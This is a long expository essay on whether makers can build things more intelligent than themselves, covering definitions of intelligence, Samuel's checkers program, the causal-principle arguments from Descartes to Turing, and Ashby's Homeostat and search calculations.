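# Whether humans can create things more intelligent than themselves, and why intelligence is treated differently from speed and strength

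## What it means for a maker to be surpassed

A thing surpasses its maker in intelligence when it solves problems and reaches goals better than the maker does, across many kinds of situation. People have long disputed whether anything could do this, and in the nineteenth century the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Strength has never provoked the same argument. Nobody is surprised that a crane can lift more than its builders could together. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), the cybernetician Ross Ashby began by noting that people had used physical power far beyond that of their own muscles for more than a century, and asked why they should not also build machines that exceed their brains. Introductions to AI still make this comparison. The one on AISafety.info uses bulldozers and aeroplanes.

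Many people think a machine that out-thinks its builder is impossible, or that nobody should build one. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) reported that ordinary people believed machines could not be original, because nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. Wiener rejected this view entirely and argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

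Whether a maker can build something more intelligent than itself depends on logic, experiments and the record of what machines have done. Even a complete answer to that question would not explain why people set intelligence apart from speed and strength, which depends on what they value and how they think of themselves. A person could accept that such machines are possible and still object to them as improper. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence*, a paper on defining intelligence for machines, that disputes over intelligence tests have grown heated because the tests bear on "how we measure and value humans".

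### Two definitions of intelligence

Psychologists have never agreed on one definition of intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions. Psychologists do agree on a statistical finding. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, as verbal and spatial puzzles do. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explains this pattern. Statisticians calculate *g* as a weighted sum of test scores, choosing the weights to capture as much as possible of the differences between people. The sum typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of those differences, according to Krakauer (2026),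 in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

Psychologists disagree about whether *g* is a cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain, or a summary that would appear even if the tests merely drew on overlapping sets of separate processes. Either way, researchers can calculate it only from differences among many individuals, so a single machine's *g* score is meaningful only relative to a chosen population. IQ has the same limitation, because testers scale the scores so that the reference group averages 100. Legg and Hutter think this suits machines badly, since some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the spread shifts as the technology advances. Krakauer calculated a counterpart of *g* for AI models and found that, among 19 of them, one factor captured 90 per cent of the variation across five standard tests. Part of that may only reflect newer models beating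 older ones at everything. The figure also compares the models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them exceeds a person.

AI researchers have wanted a definition of intelligence that covers people, dogs and programs. Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed existing definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* and found that they commonly describe an agent dealing with an environment, relate intelligence to the agent's success at some goal, and require the agent to adapt to different goals and environments. Their own definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* makes explicit that the agent must deal with possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate, so coping with one fixed and known environment does not qualify. Because this definition requires no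 reference population, it allows a direct comparison between a programmer and a program.

Gignac and Szodorai object that the definition omits novelty. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal, because practice can greatly improve performance on a familiar task. A typical adult can repeat a string of about seven digits. Two college students reached 68 and 82 digits after some 250 hours of practice, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. Yet in a separate study, people who trained on digits got no better at remembering letters. The students had gained real expertise, but nobody would call them ten times as intelligent as their classmates. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems, whose training material often includes the content of the tests, had shown achievement and expertise more than intelligence. That conclusion is now dated,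 since AI systems have since proved conjectures that no mathematician had proved, but the criterion behind it still holds. A test is evidence of intelligence only to the extent that its problems are new to whoever takes it.

### Narrow ability, general ability and capability

In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and in 2017 a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Ke Jie. Neither program could apply its skill to anything else. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of machine intelligence*, call this narrow intelligence, and reserve "general" for the ability to use the same core mental resources for a wide range of tasks. On their account, even a human who plays Go badly is more intelligent than AlphaGo because of that breadth.

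General-purpose AI systems, which write text, produce computer code and answer questions in many fields, have since made the contrast less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes their abilities as "jagged" because the same system can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. Anyone who compares such a system with a person has to decide how much each ability counts. To measure artificial general intelligence (AGI), *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, with a total of 100 per cent meaning parity with a well-educated adult. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model that year, earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57 per cent, which would have been different if the areas had been weighted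 differently.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a system separately on ten mental faculties, including reasoning, learning and social cognition, rather than giving it a single total. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but there is no agreed way to rank one that is far ahead on seven faculties and behind on three.

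Capability is a looser notion that covers whatever a person, group or machine can get done, regardless of where the ability comes from. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, built-in tools included, because developers often do not disclose the parts and the parts may not be separable. They concede that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The calculator plainly adds to what the person can get done, but it is doubtful that it adds to their intelligence. This distinction is harder to draw for a machine that never works without its tools. Speed raises a similar difficulty, since it depends partly on how well a system thinks and partly on its hardware.

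Wiener distinguished capability from intelligence in 1960, when he wrote that machines often outdo people at tasks even where they do not exceed human intelligence. Most measurements of machines record capability on some set of tasks. Inferring intelligence from the results requires evidence that the tasks were varied and unfamiliar to the machine.

### Whom the thing has to surpass

A machine might surpass the individual who built it, the best living expert in a field, or humanity as a whole, including its institutions and libraries. These are very different feats, and much disagreement comes from confusing them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines claims that AGI has arrived and finds that the verdict depends on the reference class, the group of people the machine is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues choose the well-educated adult and explicitly exclude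 the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults. Burnell and colleagues propose recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and they warn that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability. So a machine could pass either test and still fall short of what people achieve together.

The standard of the individual maker is also hard to apply to present-day AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the work also requires specialised labour and very large collections of data. The maker is therefore an organisation, and much of the material it uses was produced by people outside it.

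Checkers (draughts) shows that whether a maker has been surpassed depends on the standard used. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that a computer could learn, in only 8 to 10 hours of playing time, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. That result met the standard of surpassing the individual maker.

The best checkers players were still far ahead of Samuel's program. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the nation's foremost players, and the public took this as a sign that computers had mastered checkers. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* disputes IBM's description because Nealey's tournament results never justified it, and attributes his loss to an elementary blunder. In 1966 the program played the two contenders for the world title, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight games.

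A later program, Chinook, closed that gap. In 1992 it narrowly lost a title match to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later, so it was never settled which was the better player. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007), a paper by Chinook's developers, reports that by 1996 the program was much stronger than all human players.

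Humanity's combined knowledge of checkers is harder to surpass than any single player, because players had published and corrected one another's analysis for generations. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* reports that masters had believed for 97 years that White would always win from one position, until the program Chinook refuted them in less than a second. In 2007, Schaeffer and colleagues completed a computer proof that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, which also gave them a strategy that never loses. Even if all living masters worked together and consulted every book on the game, they could at best draw against it.

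Even so, the human literature proved largely accurate. Grandmasters had conjectured for decades that checkers was a draw, and the team used a line of play from the literature to guide its search. When it compared the main lines with published analysis, it found only unimportant errors in the analysis. The programs surpassed first the maker, then the champions and then the books, but they could do nothing except play checkers.

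### Designing a thing and setting up a process that produces it

Samuel had not worked out the moves that beat him. His program looked several moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up measured features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. It then worked backwards from those scores to choose its move, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. Samuel supplied the rules of checkers, the information that having more pieces than the opponent is good, and what he called a redundant and incomplete list of other features. He did not supply the weights of those features, or even say which were good and which bad. The program found the weights by playing, sometimes against itself, and Samuel deliberately withheld standard openings and other human knowledge of technique.

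An engineer who designs a crane specifies every girder, while someone who sets up a process specifies a goal, some materials and a rule for keeping what works, and leaves the process to arrive at the details. The second maker needs to know less about the solution beforehand, but either approach can produce a machine that beats people. Deep Blue, which Shevlin and colleagues class among systems that depend on hand-crafted rules, defeated a world chess champion by searching through far more positions than a person could.

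Most current AI systems are made by a process of the second sort, called training. A neural network is a program that passes information through layers of simple connected units, and a number, again called a weight, sets the strength of each connection. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. After a very large number of adjustments, the network can handle inputs that were not among its examples. The builders write the adjustment rule but do not set the weights by hand. In training by imitation, the examples record what people did, such as the sentences they wrote or the moves they played, and the error is the difference between the network's output and theirs. In training by trial, the network makes its own attempts and a verifier scores them. A verifier is a check that does not depend on whoever produced the answer, such as the result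 of a game, a proof checker or an experiment. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. AlphaGo played millions of games against itself in this way, with wins and losses as the verifier.

Wiener thought such methods take away the designer's effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, and that the machine may work so fast that this understanding comes too late to be useful. His example was the checkers program, which he thought had escaped the fully effective control of its maker, Arthur Samuel. Samuel disagreed in a reply published in *Science* a few months later, part of which is reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He wrote that, barring a malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions the machine seems to have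 are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Neither man doubted that the program could outplay Samuel, but they disagreed about whether a person who sets up a process has thereby put in everything it produces.

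## Whether a maker can give what it does not have

Samuel remarked that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody has put in. This resembles a much older principle that a cause cannot give its effect what the cause lacks. If the principle holds for intelligence, no maker can build anything more intelligent than itself, and we can know this without examining any machine.

### The causal principle in Descartes and Locke

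René Descartes used the principle in the third of his *Meditations* (1641) to argue that God exists. He thought it evident to reason that the complete cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing does. A stone, for example, can be produced only by something that already has everything in the stone, either in the same form or in a higher one. Descartes ranked how much reality things have by how independently they exist, with an infinite being at the top, finite beings such as people and stones below it, and properties such as heat at the bottom. He found in himself the idea of an infinite being, judged that a finite mind could not have produced it alone, and concluded that an infinite being had put it there.

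This ranking puts a genius and a fool at the same level, because both are finite beings, so the strict principle does not rule out a fool producing a genius. But Descartes also applied the principle to machines, which is closer to the modern dispute. Replying to critics of the *Meditations*, he imagined someone who has in mind the design of a very intricate machine. He argued that the intricacy must come from somewhere, whether the person has seen such a machine, knows mechanics thoroughly, or is clever enough to have invented it. On this view, a design cannot be more ingenious than whatever produced it.

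John Locke made a narrower argument in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Book IV, chapter 10. He reasoned that something must have existed from eternity, because nothing comes from nothing. If only unthinking matter had existed, thought could never have begun, since particles can only push one another about, and rearranging them gives them only new positions. He concluded that the eternal being must think. Locke added that it could not give anything else a perfection that it did not have itself, at least in a higher degree.

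Locke was writing about matter left to itself. Elsewhere in the *Essay* he allowed that God might, for all anyone can tell, have given some suitably arranged matter the power to think. His argument about particles therefore does not rule out a thinking machine built by a thinking being. Only his further remark about perfections suggests a limit on how well the machine could think, and he made that remark about God.

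Applied to machines, the principle gives this argument:

1. A cause cannot give its effect more of any perfection than the cause has.
2. Intelligence is a perfection of this kind.
3. A machine's intelligence comes entirely from its maker.
4. Therefore no machine can be more intelligent than its maker.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the same argument about strength would prove that no crane can lift more than its builders can. The obvious reply is that the crane's strength comes from its engine and fuel, so the builders are not its complete cause. Anyone who gives that reply has to explain why a machine's intelligence could not also come partly from something besides its maker. Pierre Gassendi, one of the first critics of the *Meditations*, similarly wrote that a builder gives a house its reality, but only by passing on what he has taken from elsewhere.

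### Replies from Hume and Darwin

David Hume denied that reason alone can establish the first premise. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that nobody can discover what a thing will cause just by inspecting it. People learn about causes only by finding that one kind of event regularly follows another. Before any experience, he wrote, "any thing may produce any thing". He applied this to matter and thought as well, arguing that because changes in the body regularly bring changes in thinking, people have as much reason to call matter a cause of thought as to call anything a cause.

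If Hume is right, Descartes cannot claim to know the principle before consulting experience. It might still be true as a generalisation from experience, and nobody in Hume's day had met a machine that could reason. But experience includes parents whose children are more intelligent than they are. A defender of the principle can answer that parents do not design their children and only begin a process they do not understand. A defender who says this accepts that people can cause an intelligence greater than their own, and the remaining disagreement is about which ways of causing a thing count as making it. The mathematician Alan Turing met the same difficulty in defining a machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wanted to allow machines whose engineers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, but he also had to exclude "men born in the usual manner".

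An example in Part V of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) bears on the third premise. The sceptic Philo imagines someone who admires a ship and forms a high opinion of its carpenter, then finds that the carpenter is a stupid man who copied other shipbuilders, and that the art he copied had improved over many ages of trial, error and argument. Philo is arguing against inferring one perfect creator from a well-made world. His example also shows that an excellent product is poor evidence of an excellent maker, because its excellence may come from people the maker copied.

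The shipbuilder example does not refute every form of the principle. Philo counts deliberation among the things that improved the art, so a defender can say that the ship contains no more ingenuity than all the shipbuilders had between them. The limit would then apply to the whole tradition rather than the individual. Psychologists have since tested by experiment how much understanding such a chain of copying needs.

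Charles Darwin described a process that needs no understanding. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, reduces natural selection to three facts. Offspring resemble their parents, they also differ from them in ways they can pass on, and some of these differences help them survive while most do not. Wiener called this a kind of learning by the species rather than the individual. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) Darwin extended the account to the human mind, which he thought differed from the minds of the higher animals in degree, not in kind. Robert Mackenzie Beverley, a hostile Victorian critic, accurately described what Darwin's theory implies when he protested that one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it.

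Darwin's theory contradicts the first premise, since a process with no intelligence produced intelligent beings. A religious defender can still say that natural selection was not the complete cause. Descartes had already made this kind of argument. When his critics pointed to flies, which people then believed could arise from sun, rain and earth, he answered that if flies had any perfection that lifeless things lacked, it must have come from some further cause. A defender can say the same about human minds if God made the laws under which they evolved. But then God and the laws of nature are also part of the complete cause of every machine, so the principle no longer limits a machine to the intelligence of its human builder.

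Darwin's theory does not show that people can do what evolution did. Evolution took billions of years and worked on a vast number of organisms. Human makers have less time and fewer attempts, though Turing thought they might need far fewer attempts. He gave his reasons in reply to another version of the principle, about computers.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answers

In the 1830s Charles Babbage began to design the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never completed. Ada Lovelace, who published a detailed account of it in the 1840s, wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The second phrase may mean only that the machine carries out orders, or it may mean that people must know how to do a thing before they can order a machine to do it, which would limit the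 machine to what its programmers already understand.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines Lovelace knew of gave her no reason to expect one to learn or think for itself, but that this did not make such a machine impossible. He added that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that it could imitate any other digital computer if it had enough storage and speed. If any digital computer can originate something, such an Analytical Engine could have done so too. Turing doubted that this argument had occurred to Babbage or Lovelace.

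In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing wrote that treating a machine's intelligence as only a reflection of its creator's is like crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher may be pleased that the teaching worked, but would not claim the discoveries without having told the pupil what they were. The analogy answers an argument about credit, but it does not prove that a machine can be like a pupil. Someone who denies that machines can discover anything will reject the comparison.

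Two years later Turing responded to the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. He said machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect hurriedly and carelessly. He foresaw that a critic would attribute such surprises to Turing's own mind and give the machine no credit. This objection is reasonable, since a die or a faulty switch can also surprise a person.

Turing thought the mistake came from an assumption that philosophers and mathematicians tend to make, that anyone who knows a fact instantly knows everything that follows from it. They then see no merit in working out consequences. Turing had a short program on the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the ones it had not yet given. Unlike someone who sees only the replies, a programmer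 knows the instructions, but may still have no quick way to find out what they will produce.

In *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture*, the text of a talk that the BBC broadcast in May 1951, Turing considered a program that led a machine to do something *interesting* that its programmers had not anticipated. He preferred to say that the machine had originated the behaviour, rather than that it had been implicit in the program. Requiring the behaviour to be interesting as well as surprising excludes the die and the faulty switch, although people will disagree about what is interesting.

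Turing's proposal for a "child machine" addresses a possibility that none of these replies deals with, which is that programmers must know how to do a thing before they can order a machine to do it. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation might need about a billion binary digits. He produced about a thousand a day, so sixty programmers would have needed some fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work. He suggested that they instead write a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and then teach it. They would need only a program that learns and a way to tell whether it had improved, not knowledge of how an adult solves problems.

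Turing compared this method to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to heredity, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the method to be faster than evolution because mutations are random, whereas an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to correct it. He had little evidence in 1950. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he called his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

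### How Samuel's program learned and how it played

Samuel's checkers program gave much better evidence. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explains how the program found its own weights for the features of the board. He supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, along with a count of the pieces on each side. It practiced by playing against itself as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its scoring after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. When Alpha had lost a set number of games, usually three, the program reduced Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case its scoring had reached a point that small adjustments could not improve.

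Alpha had no expert to correct its scores, so Samuel had it compare a quick judgement with a more careful one. Suppose Alpha scores a position at 4. On its next turn, it looks several moves further ahead from the new position and arrives at a score of 10. The earlier 4 was probably too low, so the features that had counted in Alpha's favour should get more weight and those that had counted against it should get less. The program kept a running record of how closely each feature agreed with such corrections and set the weights from that record. If a feature's record turned negative, the program began to treat it as a bad sign instead of a good one, or the reverse. Unhelpful features went to the back of a reserve list, and others replaced them.

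The program could learn from comparing its quick judgement with its careful one, even though both used the same imperfect scoring, because looking ahead adds information about the game. A score that is too crude to choose between two similar moves can still show that one side has lost a piece six moves later. By repeating the comparison, the program gradually brought its quick scores closer to what it would have found by looking further ahead. Samuel pointed out that a perfect version of this process would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game.

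In its first test series of 28 games, Alpha played extremely poorly at first and lost four of the first seven. Some fairly good amateurs who played against it in the third quarter of the series called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as better than average. Its learning was unstable, however, and at least 20 features held the largest weight at one time or another. Samuel revised the procedure and ran 28 more games, in which Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. These results show only that Alpha tended to beat its own previous version. Its openings were still weak, and after 28 games it had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a certain corner.

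Samuel states that the program came to outplay him but gives no scores. Wiener writes that after about a day of learning, the machine beat Samuel "rather consistently" for a considerable period. Samuel had said himself that he was no expert, and after some further instruction and practice he was able to win again. Wiener was arguing a case and gives no scores either, but he and Samuel agree that for a time Samuel regularly lost to a program he had made, at a game whose rules he had programmed into it.

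The lead did not last, and it was over a moderate player. Robert Nealey, who had lost a famous game to the program in 1962, won a rematch by post the next year with one win and five draws, according to the University of Alberta. Samuel reported in a second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program played much better but still could not outplay masters. Even a temporary lead over a mediocre player counts against the causal principle, at least for skill at one game, because the principle rules out any excess of the effect over the cause.

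### What Samuel had put in

Wiener granted that in one sense the designer had built in everything the machine did, but he argued that a programmer who had foreseen all of its new habits should have beaten it easily. Samuel's reply, as Today in Science History quotes it, is mainly about the will. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. In his view, anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines do.

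Samuel's own program supports his view about purposes. It could not change the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. Samuel noted that if he had reversed this rule, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. Without some fixed rule, it might have ended up scoring positions by something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Its quick and careful judgements would then have agreed perfectly, but it would have learned nothing about winning.

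Samuel wrote the program's instructions, which, together with the moves of each game, determined its weights. In that sense he put in the program's skill, although he did not know what the weights would be and could not play as well as the program did with them. In the same sense, anyone who learns the rules of checkers has been given perfect play, since the rules determine which moves are best. Yet Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play would involve some 10^40 choices and would take 10^21 centuries even at three billion choices a second. A beginner can therefore know the rules without knowing the best moves that follow from them.

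So a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still do more than the person who wrote them can. Lovelace's and Samuel's statements are both true if they mean that the machine follows its instructions, but neither shows that the writer's abilities limit the machine's.

One objection is that the machine may only have been faster than Samuel, since he could in principle have carried out the program's instructions with pencil and paper and made the same moves. By his figures, the program usually took about 30 seconds over a move and needed 7.5 thousandths of a second to score one position with 16 features, so it could score at most 4,000 positions in that time. A person who took a minute over each would need almost three days without sleep to choose a single move. That person would also contribute only patience, because the judgement about which features matter would still come from the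 program's practice games. Speed was essential to the result, but anyone that slow would lose a game with a time limit.

Wiener's worry was also about speed. He feared that people would understand their machines too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production months earlier. The factory would need no will to do this, because it would only be following its instructions exactly. Wiener's warning is therefore compatible with Samuel's claim that machines have no wills.

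Samuel and Wiener also differed about people. Samuel evidently expected readers to reject the idea that human action is as mechanical as a machine's. Wiener thought that the program learned by a method no different in principle from a human beginner's, and that a human player's choices are also limited, by intelligence and imagination. Turing had similarly asked how anyone can be certain that their original work did not simply grow from what others had taught them. If originality requires that nothing in a result can be traced to earlier causes, it is doubtful that anyone has ever been original, though a learning program may meet a weaker requirement.

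Samuel kept his view of Wiener for the rest of his career. In comments on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writings as showing an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and accused Wiener's followers of blaming computers for human failings. He predicted in the same comments that computers would soon handle many tasks that people had thought only humans could do. He saw no conflict between these opinions, and there is none, because a machine without purposes of its own can still be better than people at achieving the purposes they give it.

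Samuel's list of features did restrict his program. The program could choose among the features and combine some of them in pairs, but it could not invent new ones, and he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. It also had to play without some concepts that experts seemed to use, because he had tried and failed to define them. However, he found some of the features more or less by accident, and they had little to do with the usual lore of the game. The program was limited by the features he could write down rather than by how well he could play.

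## How a designer can build a better chooser than itself

In 1952, seven years before Samuel published his checkers results, Ross Ashby wrote *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He used chess as an example to examine whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. People who infer God's existence from the apparent design of the world had thought this obviously impossible. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, an introduction to Ashby's papers in a 1981 collection edited by Roger Conant, summarises his answer. A machine can show more design than it received if its designer arranges for it to use information from its own experience, and the full designer is then the person together with the environment. Ashby's 1956 paper on intelligence amplifiers explains how this could work.

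### Solving a problem by selection

Ashby argued that answers are easy to produce but hard to choose among. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, for example, has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50^13 possible strings, or about 2^73. Picking out the right one therefore takes 73 choices between two options, or 73 bits of selection. A molecule in the air turns left or right after each collision, and these turns can be read as a binary code. Ashby calculated that in this code, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

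A doodling child might also write the equation, but would just as readily write that the sum equals 2. As children learn mathematics, they stop writing the wrong versions, so they produce less and select more. Ashby thought that geniuses are likewise distinguished by their skill in discarding bad ideas, since even a kaleidoscope can generate plenty of new ones.

If solving problems is selection, a machine that selects better than its designer can solve problems that the designer cannot. Ashby expected critics to object that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. He compared this objection to one he supposed medieval engineers, who knew about levers, cogs and pulleys, must often have "proved": that no machine could amplify a man's power, because no machine worked by a man gives out more work than he puts in. Yet a modern stoker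 keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal.

The stoker uses a little of his own energy to lift coal into the furnace. The coal then burns and releases far more energy, which makes the steam that turns the wheels. Energy is conserved at both stages. The medieval argument fails because it assumes that all the energy must come from the worker's muscles.

Ashby proposed that a designer could likewise use a small selection to set off a large one. A gardener who chooses a sieve does not pick out the stones himself, and the directors of a firm who appoint a personnel manager do not choose the rest of the staff. In Ashby's telephone example, a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, a 1-bit selection because there are two options. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit selection because 2^15.6 is about 50,000.

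The gain is real in one respect, because the employer did not know the number and the process delivered it. It does not come only from Ashby's measuring the employer's choice against two plumbers and the secretary's against a whole city. The additional selection came from the directory, whose compilers had already matched names to numbers, and not from the secretary, who could only have guessed without it. The directory supplies selection as coal supplies power. This agrees with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Ashby's answer to the critic therefore depends on the machine having some source of selection other than its designer.

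### The Homeostat

Ashby imagined using a machine to search for a way to organise society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The designer connects the machine to the economy so that each affects the other. While any condition fails, the machine keeps changing the economy at random, perhaps using the noise from a vacuum tube. It stops once all the conditions hold. Ashby proved that if the combined system ever settles permanently, it does so in a state that meets the conditions. The proof is short, because the designer has built the machine so that it cannot rest in any other state. It does not show that the system will settle at all, or how soon.

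Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat, which he described in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. As a magnet moved, it changed the current that its unit sent to the other three, and their currents moved the magnet in turn. The direction and strength of these currents determined whether the magnets settled at the centre or swung out to their limits. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch kept changing the settings until the magnet returned. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations. Ashby had taken the values for the settings from a published table of random numbers, without working out which combinations would be stable.

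In one test he used a single unit and reversed a connection, which made it unstable. The first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed and the fourth worked. He also tried complications that nobody had thought of until the machine was finished. For example, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. This made the machine unstable, and its settings changed until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the instability returned, so the new settings had worked only with the fibre in place.

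Ashby also trained the Homeostat. He wanted the second magnet to move in the opposite direction whenever he pushed the first. If both moved in the same direction, he forced a third magnet to an extreme position, which made the switches step. After two such punishments the machine responded as he wanted, and it did so in all three remaining tests.

Ashby compared the Homeostat with an automatic pilot. If someone connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it keeps making every roll worse. A Homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing deviation would trigger changes of setting until one setting levelled the plane. Its designer would not need to know which way round the connections were. Ashby estimated that to make an ordinary system with 1,000 variables stable, someone must adjust at least 1,000 quantities correctly, whereas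 a designer could specify a system like the Homeostat with about six. This comparison measures the designer's effort and leaves out the time the machine spends searching.

The Homeostat had little intelligence in the broad sense. Its only goal was to stay stable, and it did not get better at searching, because each trial was unrelated to the one before. Ashby could presumably have found a stable setting himself with some patience. But the machine showed that a designer can specify what counts as success without specifying the solution, and get a solution that fits circumstances the designer never considered.

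### How long a blind search takes

One objection is that a machine that tries possibilities at random may never finish. In Ashby's chess example, each side has ten men, and each man has about six possible moves. He calculated that finding the best next two moves for each side would take nearly a billion billion years at a million possibilities a second. He miscounted by multiplying as if all ten men moved at every turn. A chess player moves one man at a time, so there are about 60 options at each turn and about 13 million sequences of four moves, which his machine would check in 13 seconds. The number still grows by a factor of 60 with every further move, so the objection holds for a longer search.

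His main example avoids this mistake. Suppose a solution has 1,000 components and each has 100 options. If the machine can test only complete combinations, there are 100^1000, or 10^2000, to test. At one a second, this would take about 3 × 10^1992 years. A machine that tested a million every microsecond would still need about 3 × 10^1980 years, so speed hardly helps. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs at most 100 trials per component, or 100,000 in total. At one a second, it would finish in a little over a day.

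A machine can divide a problem in this way only if a trial shows whether one component is right, regardless of the others. A cheap combination lock may click when one wheel reaches the correct position, so a thief can find the numbers one at a time. A good lock opens only when every wheel is correct and gives no sign of partial success, so the thief has to try whole combinations. Some problems fall between these extremes because one part affects another but not the reverse. The machine can then settle the first part before moving on to the second. Other problems can be divided only while a quantity that links two parts stays constant.

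Ashby thought that many economic problems could be at least partly divided. He argued that many quantities in the physical world, and probably in economies, stay constant for long periods. He also cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had calculated that an electrical switching network able to perform every possible function would need an absurdly high number of switching elements. Engineers managed with far fewer because the functions they wanted were simpler and divided into separate groups of variables. This is suggestive, but it does not show that the same is true of unemployment and wages, and Ashby acknowledged that nobody had adequately explored the question.

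A designer can also shorten a search in other ways. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune within months by calculating where it should be, when searching the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. Similarly, a designer can have the machine search a model of the economy, which is faster than experimenting on the real one and doesn't risk people's jobs. It also helps if small changes have small effects, because the searcher can then keep moving in whichever direction brings improvement. Aircraft designers can often search this way. This is often impossible in chess because moving a rook by one square may abruptly change the value of a position, so Ashby thought chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

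Ashby also calculated the shortest possible search. If every test could rule out half of the remaining possibilities, the machine would need one test for each binary digit in the answer. For 1,000 components with 100 options each, that is 6,644 tests, which would take less than two hours at one a second. The search time for real problems lies between two hours and 10^1992 years. Ashby concluded only that the upper figure does not prove his method useless.

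### What random trials contribute

Ashby met a different criticism in March 1952 at the ninth Macy conference, one of a series of meetings on cybernetics sponsored by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation. Two engineers there, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected to the role of randomness in his argument. They argued that random variation adds no information and works no better than going through the possibilities systematically.

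They were right about randomness on its own. Suppose one combination out of 390,625 is correct and nothing indicates which. A systematic search never repeats a trial, so it finds the answer after about 195,000 trials on average, half as many as a random search that may repeat itself. The Homeostat's switches stepped from one position to the next, so it did not need to choose at random while it was running. The randomness was in the values that Ashby had wired to those positions beforehand. A non-random list with the same proportion of stable settings could have worked as well.

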